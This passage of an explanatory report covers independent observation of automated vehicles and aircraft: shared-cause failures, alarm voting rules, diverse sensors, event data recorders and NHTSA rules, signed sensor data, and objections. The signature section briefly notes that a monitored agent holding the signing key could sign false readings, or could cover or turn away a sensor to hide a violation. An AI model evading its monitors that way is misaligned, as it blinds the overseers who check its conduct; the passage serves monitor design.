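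The result depends heavily on $\beta$, which usually can't be measured directly because shared failures are too rare. Engineers often estimate it by scoring how well they have separated the systems. Software is a particular concern, because two copies of a program with the same fault will give the same wrong answer to the same input. *GURU* (2026), a paper on AI agents for critical engineering work, reports that experience with digital control equipment in nuclear plants has shown such faults to be the main common-cause concern. The established defence is to use different designs.

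### Voting and different sensor types

Engineers also have to decide how many observers must agree before the system acts. In the table below, each observer misses 10% of violations and raises a false alarm in 1% of safe cases. The third column assumes that a tenth of the misses have a cause that affects every observer. False alarms are independent throughout.

| The system acts if an alarm comes from | Missed violations, all independent | Missed violations, a tenth shared | False alarms |
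|---|---|---|---|
| A single observer | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Either of two | 1% | 1.8% | 2% |
| Both of two | 19% | 18.2% | 0.01% |
| At least two of three | 2.8% | 3.3% | 0.03% |

The best rule depends on whether a missed alarm or a false alarm is worse. A plant that can shut down safely may do so when either of two alarms goes off. An unwanted push from MCAS is dangerous, so the revised software requires the two sensors to agree, even though the aircraft will sometimes lose MCAS when one sensor is correct. Using three sensors is a compromise, and it also lets the system identify a single false reading.

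Different types of sensors are less likely to fail for the same reason, which is why motion sensors could expose false lidar positions in the spoofing tests. However, the sensors may share a power supply, a computer or the software that combines their data.

A different type of sensor helps only if the software uses what that sensor detects. The Cruise vehicle's side camera showed the trapped pedestrian's legs, which the lidar largely missed. As on the 737 MAX, correct information was available, but the system did not act on it.

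### Outside cameras and event recorders

A camera that belongs to someone else can observe what a vehicle does without using the vehicle's own sensors or software, as the cameras on Austin's school buses did. But the same conditions may impair both. Low sun that blinds the vehicle's camera can also blind a street camera facing the same way, while a street camera facing the other way may have a clear view.

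An event data recorder inside a vehicle saves measurements such as speed, braking and throttle position around the time of a crash. The record doesn't depend on anyone's later account, but the measurements come from the vehicle's own sensors, so if a speed sensor is wrong, the recorder will save the wrong speed.

The original US rule required vehicle event data recorders to save the last 5 seconds before a crash, with two readings per second. A December 2024 rule increased this to 20 seconds and ten readings per second. The longer recording covers up to 95% of the stages of crossing an intersection, according to NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026), and the faster rate can capture brief events such as a driver pressing the wrong pedal.

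NHTSA changed the rule again in May 2026, delaying the new requirements. They were due to apply to all new vehicles with recorders from September 2027. Large manufacturers must now meet them in 25% of those vehicles from September 2028, 50% from September 2029, 75% from September 2030 and all from September 2031. Small manufacturers have until September 2032.

The rule doesn't require vehicles to have recorders, though a safety group told NHTSA that more than 99% already have one. Manufacturers had warned that they might disable some recorders if they could not redesign them in time. NHTSA cited this risk as one reason for the delay, since a disabled recorder would provide no data.

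Even the improved recorders will leave gaps that matter for driverless cars. A recorder saves data only if an event is severe enough to trigger it, and a light collision with a pedestrian might not be. The added seconds of data also cover only the time before the crash, so they would not have shown the Cruise vehicle dragging the pedestrian afterwards.

Another type of recorder logs whether a person or the automated system was driving. The engineering body IEEE has a standard for these recorders, and one of its groups asked NHTSA to adopt it. NHTSA declined because the request was outside the scope of the rule. The agency is taking part in international work on a regulation for automated driving that may cover such recorders.

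Crash reporting falls under the separate federal order that NHTSA cited in its audit of Tesla. Under the version that took effect in June 2025, companies must report a crash within five days if an automated driving or driver-assistance system was on in the 30 seconds before it and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, involved a pedestrian or cyclist, or set off an airbag. A recorder can supply evidence for the report but doesn't send the report to the regulator.

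### What a signature can prove

A sensor can attach a digital signature to its data, which is a code calculated from the data and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the data came from the holder of the secret key and that nobody has changed it since.

A valid signature does not prove that a sensor reading is true. The miscalibrated sensor on the Lion Air aircraft could have correctly signed every false angle it reported. A lidar receiving false laser pulses would likewise produce a validly signed record of an object that wasn't there, because the false pulses arrive before the data is signed.

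An incomplete account can also carry a valid signature. The 14-second Cruise video ended before the vehicle started moving again, yet a signature would still have confirmed the video as authentic. If the vehicle had numbered and signed each short segment of a continuous recording, an investigator could have noticed that later segments were missing.

If the signing key is stored on the agent's own computer, the agent may be able to sign a false reading. Sealing the key inside the sensor prevents this, but the agent could still cover the sensor or point it away from the violation.

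### Objections to independent observers

The agent often has the best view of what it is doing. A street camera probably would not have shown the pedestrian's legs under the Cruise vehicle as clearly as the vehicle's own side camera did. An independent observer can interpret the agent's raw data separately, as Cruise's remote staff did with the vehicle's video. This protects against mistakes in the agent's software, but it doesn't help if the cameras are blocked or receive a false signal.

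Outside observers also have blind spots. A bus camera records nothing on streets without a bus, and a lidar checker can miss low objects. An observer can still be useful if its blind spots differ from the agent's. Its operator should record unobserved trips as unknown rather than safe. Otherwise, the violation rate will appear to fall whenever a camera breaks.

False alarms are a safety problem. A car that stops suddenly for an obstacle in another lane may be hit from behind, and false warnings can distract a crew in an emergency. A milder response can help. In Bansal and colleagues' tests, the checker that used lane estimates usually released the throttle instead of braking hard for an obstacle in the next lane. In a separate simulation, the checker sent the missed obstacle's location to the driving software so that it could plan a new route, and the car completed 29 of 39 runs.

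The 737 MAX law also requires a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. Aviation Week's *New Federal Law Mandates Safety System Upgrades For 737 MAX* describes it as a switch. It could reduce confusion when a sensor fails, but a crew that misjudged the situation could also silence a real warning.

Independent observation costs money, though sometimes very little. NHTSA estimated that upgrading a recorder would cost from $0.87 for a software change to $2.20 for new hardware, or $13 million to $34 million a year across the industry. The agency couldn't estimate how many lives the additional data would save, so its figures don't show whether the benefits exceed the costs. Retrofitting an aircraft is a larger job, and the law requires Boeing to pay for the 737 MAX upgrades.

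The loss of privacy is harder to measure. Recorders collect information about how people drive, and outside cameras also film bystanders. Recorders limit the intrusion by continually overwriting their data unless a crash causes them to save it. Under the Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the saved data belongs to the vehicle's owner or lessee, and others can obtain it only under certain exceptions. This protects private drivers, but a driverless taxi's data may belong to the company whose conduct is under investigation.
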